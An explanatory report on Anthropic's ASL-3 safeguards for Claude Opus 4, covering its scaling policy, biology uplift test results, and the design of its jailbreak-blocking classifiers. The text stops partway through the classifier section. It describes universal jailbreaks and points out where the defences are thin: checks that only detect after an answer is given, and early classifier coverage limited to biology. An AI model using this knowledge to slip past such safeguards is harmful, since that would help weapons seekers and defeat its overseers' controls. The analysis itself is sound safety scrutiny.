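# Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4: what the May 2025 public reports claimed and showed

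## What did Anthropic publish in May 2025, and under what rules?

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released two language models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Opus 4, the more capable of the two, was the first model Anthropic released under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. Sonnet 4 came out under ASL-2, the baseline that had covered every earlier Claude model. The extra safeguards are meant to reduce the risk that a sufficiently capable model could help people with little specialist training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

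Anthropic unveiled the models at its first developer conference, in San Francisco. Goldman and Nolan (2025) reported the launch for Fortune in *Anthropic, now worth $61 billion, unveils its most powerful AI models yet*, under a headline about the company's edge over OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude 4* (2025), is mostly about coding and mentions ASL-3 in one clause near the end. Paying subscribers got both models and free users got Sonnet 4. Developers could use either model through Anthropic's API or the cloud platforms of Amazon and Google. Readers who want an account of the safeguards need four other documents and the policy that Anthropic says the safeguards satisfy.

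### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. In this voluntary policy, the company commits not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures keep the risk at an acceptable level. Version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4, and is the version that applies throughout this report.

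The policy sets capability thresholds and required safeguards. A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a model becomes too dangerous for its existing protections. The required safeguards are the stronger standard of protection that Anthropic must meet once a model reaches that level.

Version 2.2 has four thresholds, two for CBRN weapons and two for the automation of AI research. The relevant one for Opus 4 is CBRN-3, which a model reaches if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. In an appendix, Anthropic compares what an attacker could achieve with full access to the model with what one could achieve using only the online resources of 2023. Both attackers have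 funding and up to a year, and neither starts with specialised expertise. Anthropic concedes in a footnote that this comparison is hard to make in practice.

The policy words CBRN-3 in two slightly different ways. The main text has "create/obtain and deploy", while the appendix has "obtaining, producing, or deploying". Read literally, only the appendix version would cover a model that helped with just one of those steps. Anthropic used both versions in its May 2025 documents without noting the difference.

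The next threshold up, CBRN-4, concerns help to state weapons programmes that already have expert teams. Anthropic expected this threshold to require a further level, ASL-4, and concluded that Opus 4 was well short of CBRN-4.

An AI Safety Level (ASL) is a set of safeguards, though until October 2024 Anthropic also used the term for the models themselves. Each level includes deployment measures, which govern how people may use the model, and security measures, which protect the model from theft. A threshold does not always require raising both. For example, the lower of the two AI research thresholds requires ASL-3 security but not ASL-3 deployment measures, while CBRN-3 requires both.

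The ASL-3 Deployment Standard requires safeguards that are "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". The ASL-3 Security Standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Under the much lower ASL-2 baseline, Anthropic trains its models to refuse harmful requests, enforces a usage policy and gives people a way to report dangerous outputs. Its security only has to stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 is meant to protect against determined attackers, up to sophisticated criminal or terrorist groups, but not against state programmes that specifically target Anthropic.

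Both standards break down into criteria. For deployment there are seven:

- a map of the ways in which an attacker could misuse the model
- several layers of defence
- red-teaming
- fast repair of any breach
- continued monitoring
- rules for trusted users who get a less restricted model
- equivalent protection when the model runs on another company's platform

There are four criteria for security, covering threat modelling, alignment with established security frameworks, audits and, again, third-party platforms. Few of the criteria contain a number, which leaves a lot to Anthropic's judgement. In a footnote on red-teaming, the company explains that it has not fixed the hours of testing, the level of access or the pass mark, because a sensible pass mark depends on how well its other defences work.

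Under the policy, Anthropic tests a new model and writes up the results in a Capability Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the company's compliance with the policy, then decide whether the model is far enough below the thresholds to stay at ASL-2. If they cannot establish that it is, the company must act as though the model had crossed them. It then compiles a Safeguards Report for each required safeguard, which makes what the policy calls an affirmative case that the measures meet the standard. The same two people decide whether the case succeeds. They share their decision with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. If the case fails, Anthropic must restrict deployment of the model and further scaling.

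### The vocabulary of the reports

Model weights are the trained numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own machines without the developer's safeguards. The policy needs two standards because filters on Anthropic's service don't restrict someone who has stolen the weights.

A jailbreak is a way of writing prompts that gets a user of the service past the model's refusals. Many jailbreaks work on one question and fail on the next, but a universal jailbreak works on most questions in a domain, so a person who has one can keep getting help. Anthropic's reports are mainly about universal jailbreaks, particularly those it calls "highly effective", meaning that the model's answers remain detailed and accurate once the safeguards are bypassed.

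A classifier is a program that sorts content into categories. This one is a second language model that reads what users send to Claude and what Claude writes back, and blocks material in a prohibited category. It works separately from Claude's own training to refuse, so an attacker has to defeat both. Anthropic calls it a constitutional classifier because the company trains it on synthetic examples generated from a written set of rules, the "constitution".

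Red-teaming means asking people to attack a system as an adversary would, to find its weaknesses before real attackers do. The red-teamers in these documents include Anthropic staff, outside biosecurity specialists and members of the public who took part for prize money.

Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from a model compared with the other tools available. To measure it, researchers give one group the model and another group only the internet, set both the same task and compare the results. Anthropic often uses a helpful-only model, a version of Claude without its safeguards, for these trials because a model that refuses to answer would look less dangerous than it is. The helpful-only version also shows what an unrestricted user could get, so researchers can check how much of that a jailbreak recovers.

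### The four documents

The announcement, a web post of about 1,200 words, is the shortest of the four. In it, Anthropic explains to a general reader which protections it had switched on and why. It describes the step as a precaution, since it had not determined that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, and reserves the right to remove or adjust the protections if further testing shows that the model is below the threshold.

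Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) contains the evidence about the model itself. It is 123 pages long and covers both Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. A system card is a developer's account of how it tested a model and what it found. Much of this one deals with other subjects, such as bias and whether the model deceives its users, and the tests that the RSP requires begin on page 87. Those tests assess how dangerous the models' abilities could be, and thus which level of protection each model needed. They cover CBRN weapons, autonomous work such as software engineering and AI research, and cyber attacks. The CBRN test results that Anthropic reports concern biology. Anthropic ran no chemical weapons evaluations of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. It left nuclear and radiological testing to the US National Nuclear Security Administration and does not publish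 the results.

*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025), the activation report, is the main source on what Anthropic put in place. Its 25 pages cover both halves of ASL-3, with about five pages on deployment measures and eight on security. The appendices reprint the ASL-2 and ASL-3 standards in full, and two tables match each measure to the criterion it is supposed to meet. The tables show that Anthropic has something to list under every heading, but not whether each item is good enough.

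Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is the only one of the four documents whose main purpose is to argue that a standard has been met, in this case the ASL-3 deployment standard. Also 25 pages long, it is the public version, with sensitive material removed, of the Safeguards Report that the RSP requires. Anthropic first explains how it interprets "robust", then describes the attackers it has in mind and the measures against them. It then reports the test results and judges how likely various kinds of attacker are to succeed. The company acknowledges that other readings of the standard are possible, including stricter ones.

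As far as the record shows, Anthropic published nothing comparable on security. The RSP calls for a Safeguards Report on each required safeguard, of which there are two for a model treated as having crossed CBRN-3, so Anthropic should have written one for security as well. It publicly promised only summaries, and the security pages of the activation report can reasonably count as one, though they only describe controls. In the activation report, Anthropic refers readers to the deployment safeguards report for a fuller discussion of whether the deployment measures suffice, but it names no counterpart for security. It also says there that it believes its deployment measures meet the required standard, and makes no equally direct statement about the security measures.

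In the deployment safeguards report, Anthropic considers an attacker who steals the weights, but dismisses the possibility in a few sentences that rely on the security controls without examining them. Anthropic's public page of RSP updates lists no security safeguards report, but this is weak evidence that none was published, because the page doesn't list the deployment report either. Most likely, the security case exists inside the company and outsiders have never seen it.

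### Timeline

Anthropic had been preparing these protections for at least seven months before it used them, and it has since replaced the policy that defined them. The May 2025 claims still have to be judged against version 2.2, the policy in force when the company made them.

- 15 October 2024: Along with version 2.0 of the RSP, Anthropic publishes non-binding plans for its future ASL-3 safeguards. The deployment plan has four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring after the fact, and rapid response to jailbreaks. All four reappear in the May 2025 reports. The security plan is a long list of mostly familiar practices. It does not include the limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which Anthropic would later single out as its most distinctive control.
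- Early 2025: Sharma and colleagues publish *Constitutional Classifiers*, the research behind the new filters. As Anthropic summarises it, 405 invited red-teamers put in more than 3,000 estimated hours against an early version. None found a universal jailbreak that drew out answers as detailed as an unguarded model's on most of the test questions. In a later public challenge, four participants did get through all eight questions.
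- 31 March 2025: Version 2.1 of the RSP adds the CBRN-4 threshold and splits the AI research threshold in two.
- 14 May 2025: Version 2.2 takes effect. Its one substantive change narrows the range of insiders against whom the ASL-3 Security Standard must protect.
- 22 May 2025: Anthropic releases Opus 4 under ASL-3 and Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.
- July and September 2025: Anthropic revises the system card, adding a footnote and correcting figures for a coding test.
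- 24 February 2026: Version 3.0 replaces the policy with what Anthropic calls a comprehensive rewrite. The company now publishes Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its safety goals, and Risk Reports, which assess the risk from all its deployed models together. By July 2026 it had reached version 3.4.

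## Was ASL-3 activated as a precaution or because the policy required it?

Anthropic called the activation of ASL-3 a precaution, which is accurate in that the company did not know whether Claude Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need the extra protection. But the word is misleading if it suggests that ASL-3 was optional. Anthropic's own policy required it because the company had not shown by the release date that the model was safely below the CBRN-3 threshold.

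### The claim and the rule

In the system card, Anthropic says it has not determined whether Opus 4 has "definitively passed" the threshold. Because it cannot clearly rule this out, it is deploying the model under ASL-3 as a "precautionary, provisional action". In the announcement, Anthropic makes the same claim and leaves open the possibility of lifting the protections later. It is more definite that Opus 4 does not need ASL-4 and that Sonnet 4 does not need ASL-3.

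Under version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic can keep a new model at ASL-2 only if it shows that the model is unlikely to reach any threshold, barring surprising advances in the techniques people use to improve a finished model. It must identify the most likely and most damaging forms of misuse and run tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the skills they require. Testers must try to get the best performance out of the model, using versions without safety training and the kinds of tools a realistic attacker would have. Anthropic must also estimate how far results might improve before the next round of tests. If it cannot show that the model is unlikely to reach a threshold, it must treat the model as having crossed that threshold, upgrade it to ASL-3 and check that ASL-4 is unnecessary.

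The rule therefore applies equally to a model that has crossed the threshold and one that Anthropic cannot show is below it. The policy's glossary describes ASL-3 as the level required "when a model cannot be certified as ASL-2 appropriate", which was the case for Opus 4.

In the background section of the announcement, Anthropic explains that it must apply a higher standard if a model reaches a threshold, or if it has not yet determined that the model is far enough below one. In the section on its reasons, it writes that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution" and use a higher standard even when it is not sure the model needs it. Someone who read only the second passage would think Anthropic had gone beyond its policy. The system card has a similar inconsistency. The chapter on the policy's tests opens by listing ASL-3 as "required" for Opus 4, but on the same page Anthropic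 calls the decision precautionary.

The best support for the view that Anthropic activated ASL-3 by choice is a footnote in its policy. In it, Anthropic expects there may be a long period in which models are not demonstrably close to a threshold, but in which it cannot rule out the risk to its satisfaction and so will "choose to implement" the safeguards. However, the footnote is attached to the sentence that requires the safeguards, and it reads more naturally as an explanation of why that requirement may apply early. Anthropic's discretion lay in the earlier step of deciding whether the tests showed that Opus 4 was "sufficiently below" the threshold. The policy sets no number for this, so the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had considerable room for judgment. Once they decided that the tests did not show it, the policy required ASL-3.

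Because the policy required ASL-3, the release depended on the case in the Safeguards Report. If ASL-3 had been optional, weak safeguards would have been embarrassing, but Anthropic could still have released the model under ASL-2. Anthropic acted as if it were bound by the requirement. In the public version of the report, it says it implements its measures "in order to meet the standard".

"Required" here still means required by a voluntary policy. Billy Perrigo pointed out in his TIME report on the launch, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, that Anthropic itself judges whether it is complying, and that a breach carries no outside penalty except possible damage to its reputation.

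### Anthropic chose ASL-3 before it finished the assessment

The word "precautionary" best fits Anthropic's early decision to strengthen its safeguards. In the activation report, Anthropic says that after its previous launch, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it decided to put enhanced protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It had concluded that Sonnet 3.7 could stay at ASL-2 but thought that a model in the near future might not. Anthropic says it made the decision because it wanted to be ready before the protections became mandatory and expected to need practice in improving them.

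Anthropic also had a commercial reason to prepare ASL-3 safeguards. If it cannot rule out that a model needs them and does not have them ready, the policy requires it to hold the model back or find interim measures that are just as strong. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Perrigo earlier in May that the company did not want to affect customers and was "trying to be proactively prepared". Anthropic presents this incentive as a strength of the policy, since a developer that neglects safety measures risks losing sales.

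The formal assessment ran alongside these preparations. Anthropic tested several snapshots of each model, saved at different points in training, including some helpful-only versions. Its Frontier Red Team wrote up the results, and the separate Alignment Stress Testing team reviewed and criticised them before the final decision. In the system card, Anthropic presents the use of ASL-3 as the result of this process, saying that it could not conclusively rule out dangerous capabilities and that this "led to our precautionary decision".

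These accounts are compatible if Anthropic in effect decided twice. It first planned, voluntarily, to use ASL-3 whatever the tests showed. It later made the ruling that the policy demands. If the tests had cleared Opus 4, keeping to the plan would have exceeded Anthropic's obligations, and "precaution" would have been accurate without qualification. The tests did not clear it, so the policy required the safeguards Anthropic had already planned to use.

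The early decision may also have reduced Anthropic's incentive to find out whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Anthropic distinguishes "rule-out" tests, which can show that a model is below a threshold, from "rule-in" tests, which can show that it is above. Rule-in tests are harder, partly because they usually need human participants. For the Claude 4 models, Anthropic prioritized rule-out tests and concentrated on ruling out ASL-4 for both models and ASL-3 for Sonnet 4, not on establishing that Opus 4 had definitely passed CBRN-3. Anthropic truthfully said it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 had passed that threshold, but this was partly because it had not prioritized the tests that could show it.

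### The evidence from the biology tests

The test closest to the threat that Anthropic describes was a trial of planning. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Two contractors, SepalAI and Mercor, supplied the participants, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. (Anthropic ran a separate trial with a jailbroken model to test its safeguards.)

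The control group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic divides each model group's score by the control group's to get what it calls uplift, which was 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Under the same updated rubric, Sonnet 3.7 had an uplift of 1.53 times. Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure.

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times was under that limit, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. This was sensible given how small the groups were. The control group scored 25%, so the Opus 4 group would have reached the limit at 70%, and it scored 63%, plus or minus 13 percentage points. The control group's score had the same margin, which makes the ratio even less certain.

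Anthropic considered an uplift of 5 times a sign of significant additional risk. No model could have reached that figure in this trial, because the control group scored 25%, and five times that is 125%. Anthropic's alternative threshold was a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which it does not define alongside the result. If the term means the difference between the two groups' scores, that threshold was also impossible to reach, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. The trial could therefore help show that a model was below the risk threshold, but it could do little to show that one had crossed it.

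Two longer virology tasks gave more worrying results. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed them with Deloitte and Signature Science. The model worked as an agent, using tools over many steps to design a workflow and laboratory protocols for acquiring a pathogen. Anthropic set the rule-out line at 50% and the rule-in line at 80%, and scores in between called for further evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83% on the first task (best of five attempts), above the rule-in line. Anthropic says only that its concern increased because of the model's higher performance on the two tasks. Most of the improvement came from designing molecular sequences, not from the laboratory protocols.

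Deloitte's biosecurity staff also questioned the models over three days. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the route to a biological weapon. They also reported that it still performed poorly in other important parts and made critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Sonnet 4 showed smaller improvements, which they judged were not enough to increase harm. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had tried.

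The main results that Anthropic published for the ASL-3 question are as follows.

| Test | Anthropic's bar | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-acquisition trial | Acceptable at 2.8× or less | 2.53× | 1.70× | 1.53× |
| Long virology task 1 | Rule out below 50%, rule in above 80% | 83% | 55% | Below Sonnet 4 |
| Long virology task 2 | Rule out below 50%, rule in above 80% | 72% | 63.5% | Below Sonnet 4 |
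| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above | Above |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 | 18 |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | One complete, viable design | None | None | None |

The knowledge questions and the DNA test suggest that Opus 4 is below the threshold, although Anthropic considers the human grading of the knowledge questions unreliable. The image questions no longer distinguish between models, since even Sonnet 3.7 beat the experts. Opus 4 matched or beat human scores on three of four sets of general laboratory questions but fell well short on the fourth, interpreting figures, so it did not meet the bar of human performance on all four.

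None of these tests involved a laboratory. Anthropic acknowledges that it is not sure how uplift on a test translates into real-world uplift, and that experts disagree about how much a lack of hands-on skill would hold a novice back. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 laboratory trial in which some participants had a version of Claude and others had only the internet. Claude gave no measurable advantage. But the trial had only eight participants, the protocols were basic, and the internet-only group did surprisingly well, so the result is weak evidence either way. Anthropic was co-sponsoring a larger follow-up study.

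The results justify Anthropic's refusal to rule out that Opus 4 had crossed CBRN-3, but they do not settle whether it did. The virology score of 83% is the strongest evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. However, every plan contained critical failures, which is a good reason to doubt it.

Kaplan described the same uncertainty more starkly to TIME. He said that someone might try to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". He said that Opus 4 had performed significantly better in the uplift trials than Google search or earlier models. Anthropic was not claiming to know that the model was risky, he said, only that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out". He said that the company wanted to "bias towards caution" in that situation, though the policy makes this a rule rather than a preference.

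### Two wordings of the threshold

Whether Opus 4 had passed CBRN-3 also depends on which of the policy's two wordings is applied. The system card follows the main text's "and deploy", while the activation report quotes the appendix's "or deploying". Perrigo's summary for TIME also uses "or".

Because Opus 4's abilities were so uneven, it matters whether the threshold requires significant help with any one step or with the whole route, including deployment. If one step is enough, the planning trial and the red-teamers' findings bring the model very close to the threshold and perhaps over it. If the whole route is required, its poor performance on other key steps is strong evidence that it fell below the threshold. The planning trial was about acquisition, and its participants, who had two days to write a plan, are a weak stand-in for the attacker in the appendix, who has funding and up to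 a year.

Anthropic probably did not rely on either sentence alone. It admits in another footnote to the policy that it is uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. It keeps a confidential list of CBRN capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its protections, and plans to share it with government AI institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Outsiders can therefore check the published scores against the published bars, but cannot tell what "definitively passed" would have meant.

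### Could Anthropic really rule out Sonnet 4?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who also criticised a change to the security standard shortly before the launch, raised the opposite objection. He doubted that Anthropic could rule out CBRN-3 for Sonnet 4 or other models weaker than Opus 4. The policy requires the company to allow for the extra performance that a realistic attacker could get from a model with better tools and more effort. Greenblatt thought the evidence was far too weak for Anthropic to be confident about this, given that models already outperformed expert virologists on some of the best available proxy tasks. He applied the same criticism at least as strongly to other developers, and acknowledged that Anthropic was more open about its reasoning.

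According to the system card, Sonnet 4's uplift of 1.70 times was far below the 2.8 threshold and only slightly above Sonnet 3.7's. Deloitte's testers rated Sonnet 4 similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly below Opus 4. Anthropic planned further tests of Sonnet 4 but did not expect them to change its decision.

This is good evidence that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but weaker evidence that it was safely below the threshold. Anthropic admits that the uplift trial used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4, which was probably less capable than the released model. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the two long virology tasks, which puts it in the middle zone Anthropic had set aside for additional evaluation. Anthropic says the model "remains below our rule-in threshold", but under the policy a model stays at ASL-2 only if Anthropic can rule out the danger, which is a much harder test to pass.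 Greenblatt's doubt remains valid on this point. If Anthropic had read Sonnet 4's results as cautiously as Opus 4's, it might have put both models under ASL-3.

### The promise to define ASL-4

In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, freelance journalist Garrison Lovely accused Anthropic of dropping a promise it made in the first version of its policy, in 2023, to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". The idea was that a developer should know what the next danger level looks like before it builds a model at the current one. Lovely pointed out that Anthropic was now treating Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model and claiming to have ruled out ASL-4, while its policy still didn't publicly define ASL-4.

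An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was outdated and referred him to the October 2024 revision, which had changed the meaning of the levels. After he published, the company added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise was more specific because it also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model approaching the next level.

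The policy documents support part of each side's case. Version 2.2 defined CBRN-4, the threshold for helping state weapons programmes, and Anthropic expected a model that reached it to require ASL-4. But the policy did not define the ASL-4 protections, and Anthropic said only that it planned to provide more information in a future update.

Anthropic also withdrew the promise in writing before it released Opus 4. In the changelog for version 2.1, dated 31 March 2025, it says it has "decided not to maintain" the commitment to define the next level's evaluations in advance, because dangerous capabilities do not naturally fall into discrete levels. It promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it moves to a new set of safeguards. The argument is defensible, and the withdrawal means that Anthropic did not break the policy in force in May 2025. But it is fair to say that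 Anthropic dropped the commitment "quietly". The spokesperson had sent Lovely to the October 2024 revision, whose changelog does not announce the withdrawal. On its public page of policy updates, Anthropic describes version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentions the new promise without saying that it replaced an old one.

One reader of Lovely's article asked whether the precautionary wording technically exempted Anthropic from its 2023 promise, since the company had never said that Opus 4 definitely reached the ASL-3 threshold. A literal reading of the promise might have supported that argument, but Anthropic did not need it because it had dropped the promise seven weeks earlier.

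The lack of ASL-4 warning tests with clear pass marks did affect the assessment of Opus 4. Anthropic used three kinds of test to rule out ASL-4 for biology:

- A set of creative biology questions had no clear pass mark. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 and Sonnet 3.7 averaged 0.41, which Anthropic treats as weak evidence that little had changed.
- On six computational biology tasks, the models were clearly below the rule-out bar on four. Some of the higher scores on the others came from answers that the models could find in the scientific literature.
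- One outside expert spent two days testing versions without safeguards and found Opus 4 about as capable as Sonnet 3.7.

All three support the same conclusion, and CBRN-4 is a much higher threshold than CBRN-3. Still, that conclusion relied heavily on the similarity to Sonnet 3.7 and on expert judgement, and few limits were fixed in advance.

### What happened to the classification afterwards

Anthropic appears never to have announced whether Opus 4 had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold. In September 2025 it still described the activation as precautionary, and said that it applied its real-time classifiers to models for which it could not rule out meaningful help to attackers, so far only the Opus 4 family. The *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2025), finalised that October, concluded that Opus 4 could not automate AI research to the degree that would have triggered further requirements,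 but that is a separate threshold, unrelated to biological weapons. The entries on the company's policy page up to August 2026 do not settle the CBRN question either.

Anthropic kept using ASL-3 protections after the uncertainty that had prompted them ended. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Claude Opus 4.6* records that Anthropic also classed that model, released in February 2026, as ASL-3. He agreed with the classification but thought the process behind it was breaking down. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher, but admitted that this was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model so as not to rely on those assessments alone. When it had similar doubts about Opus 4 and biological weapons,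 it had treated the threshold as crossed.

Later that month Anthropic replaced the whole policy. It had found the old policy's thresholds much more ambiguous in practice than it expected. Models had enough biological knowledge to pass the tests that were easy to run, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high. This had been true of Opus 4 since its release. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the ASL-3 protections would continue across the company's models, though he regarded the new policy more as a plan of action than as a set of commitments.

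In 2026 Anthropic replaced the CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 thresholds with CB-1, which concerns known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2, which concerns novel ones. It had revised the threshold for novel weapons by 26 May, when version 3.3 of the policy took effect, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists that revision among the policy changes. Anthropic no longer has a CBRN-3 threshold to judge Opus 4 against, so the follow-up finding it mentioned in May 2025 is now unlikely to appear.

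## What were the deployment protections meant to stop, and how did they work?

After deciding to treat Claude Opus 4 as a CBRN-3 model, Anthropic designed its deployment safeguards mainly to stop a person with basic scientific training who needs the model's help for weeks or months. Such a person would have to get past the safeguards repeatedly, so Anthropic focused on preventing universal jailbreaks and worried much less about a single harmful answer.

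### The attacker Anthropic had in mind

Anthropic has published only an outline of its threat model because it fears details could encourage attempts. It consulted biosecurity specialists from Deloitte, SecureBio and elsewhere, including at a meeting that the Frontier Model Forum organised. The activation report says these discussions led Anthropic to conclude that making the weapons it worries about takes a lot of knowledge and skill, often fails, and frequently includes one or more bottleneck steps. Anthropic therefore expects most of the risk from AI to come from help with long processes that require repeated interactions. The deployment safeguards report puts this help at dozens of queries over weeks, if not months.

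*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which presents the research behind the classifiers, explains why this leads to a focus on universal jailbreaks. It argues that a model gives a novice significant uplift only if it helps with the vast majority of the questions that come up along the way. Its answers must also be reliable, because a novice usually can't check them, and detailed and specific, because general knowledge isn't enough.

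Sharma and colleagues also sketch a simple model of a scientific process as a series of steps that someone must complete in order. If the steps are independent, small weaknesses in the help that person gets add up quickly. For example, a person with a 90% chance of success at each of 20 steps has only about a 12% chance of completing all of them. Real steps are neither independent nor equally difficult, and the researchers present their model as an illustration, not an estimate. But it shows why Anthropic cares how much a jailbreak damages Claude's answers, since an attacker gains much less from a jailbreak that makes Claude vague or wrong than from one that leaves its abilities intact.

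In the announcement, Anthropic says the new deployment measures do not aim to:

- address problems unrelated to CBRN weapons
- defend against jailbreaks that are not universal
- prevent people from extracting single pieces of commonly available information, although the measures may sometimes do so

In the deployment safeguards report, Anthropic also says it provisionally left out of its main analysis threats that don't involve sustained use of the model, such as someone who quickly gets a good plan and carries it out without further help. It offers less protection against routes to a CBRN weapon that it did not prioritise. Anthropic considers both kinds of threat less likely than the ones it focused on, but says it is uncertain.

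### The classifiers covered only biological weapons at first

In a footnote to the activation report, Anthropic says that the classifiers are initially "focused exclusively on biological weapons" and that it is considering extending them to some other CBRN threats. The main text of the announcement describes them more broadly, saying that Anthropic trained them on "CBRN-related prompts and completions" and that they block "a narrow class of harmful CBRN information". The announcement probably had a similar footnote. A third-party website, AI for Less Suffering, reproduces a line that appears to come from it, in which Anthropic says it believes biological weapons "account for the vast majority of the risk".

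Anthropic could have built classifiers for chemical weapons, since Sharma and colleagues had already trained one version on them in its research. The later public challenge also used chemical weapons questions. Anthropic explains in its February 2026 Risk Report that it gave priority to biology because a biological attack could start a pandemic, whereas causing a catastrophe with chemical weapons would probably take many smaller attacks, which would give others a chance to detect them. In May 2025, the main obstacle for a person seeking help with a chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon would therefore have been Claude's own training to refuse.

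Anthropic does not appear to have published a date for adding chemical or other coverage. Its February 2026 report lists the significant changes to its safeguards since May 2025. Anthropic redacted one item, and none of the others extends the safeguards to chemical weapons. Its bug bounty still used eight biological questions at that point.

By February 2026, Anthropic's threat intelligence contractors were looking for jailbreaks relevant to chemical and biological weapons. That month, in its post on the new version of its policy, Anthropic described the ASL-3 deployment standard as "primarily about" both kinds of weapon. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained the successor classifiers on rules for all four CBRN categories. None of this establishes what the classifiers on Anthropic's public service blocked. They covered biological weapons from the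 start and may have covered chemical weapons later.

### What happens to a request

The first layer of defence, carried over from ASL-2, is Claude's training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic acknowledges that widely known universal jailbreaks can bypass such training in most AI models, so it added the classifiers.

The input classifier scans the user's entire prompt. If it flags the prompt as belonging to a prohibited category, the system blocks the request. Otherwise, Claude begins its reply and may still refuse.

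The output classifier then checks the reply as Claude writes it. At each token, a short piece of text that is often only part of a word, the classifier predicts whether the complete reply will be harmful. The system stops the reply if the score passes a set threshold. Users with ordinary questions can therefore read the answer as it appears. In the design that Sharma and colleagues describe, the output classifier receives only Claude's reply and not the prompt, so the input classifier also blocks prompts designed to disguise the reply.

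Offline monitoring uses classifiers to check conversations after they end. These classifiers can be larger and slower than the real-time ones because no user is waiting for them. In October 2024, Anthropic said it might use a cheap model to scan conversations and a more capable one to examine anything suspicious. The activation report gives three purposes: to estimate how often people get past the real-time classifiers, to find jailbreaks that could help improve them, and to measure false positives. Anthropic can monitor only what its privacy and data retention rules allow, and monitoring cannot stop an answer that the user has already received.

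Claude's refusals and the real-time classifiers are the only layers that can block an answer. Offline monitoring, the bug bounty and threat intelligence can only detect problems, which Anthropic then has to fix. In the activation report, Anthropic lists all three alongside the real-time classifiers under "defense in depth", which the policy describes as a series of layers that each catch misuse the previous ones missed. The detection layers fit that description only loosely, since the first attacker to use a new jailbreak may have the answers before Anthropic learns of it.

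By February 2026, Anthropic had also "de-emphasized" offline monitoring because it had not found it "actionable enough to prioritize". In May 2025 the company had called it an important backstop.

The blocking layers also work only while the classifiers are running. If the output classifiers fail and Claude answers harmful questions instead of returning an error, Anthropic says it will consider this somewhat worse than a period in which a universal jailbreak is available. It expects such failures to be rare.

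### How Anthropic makes the classifiers

Anthropic first writes the rules in the constitution. For Opus 4, it sorted uses of the model into three categories: those that were prohibited, those that could be legitimate but were relevant to the threat model, and those that were clearly permissible. The middle category matters because much legitimate biology overlaps with knowledge an attacker might want. Sharma and colleagues found that they needed to specify what was allowed, as well as what was prohibited, to keep the classifiers from blocking too much.

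Anthropic then uses language models to turn the rules into training examples. In the process Sharma and colleagues describe, a helpful-only model writes prompts that span the categories, then writes harmful and harmless replies to each. Another model removes examples in which the first refused by mistake. The researchers then vary the examples' wording and language but keep their meaning, so that the classifiers learn to recognise the subject in many forms. They also have a model generate new jailbreak attempts, and they add harmless text from outside contractors to reduce false positives.

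Finally, Anthropic fine-tunes language models on these examples, meaning it trains existing models further for a particular task. A fine-tuned model can be smaller and cheaper than a general-purpose model instructed to act as a classifier, and its developers can correct a weakness by adding training data.

The output classifier is harder to train because it has to judge a reply before seeing all of it. Each training example has one label, harmful or harmless, for the complete text. Sharma and colleagues train the classifier to predict that label from every partial version of the text, using the following loss, or measure of error:

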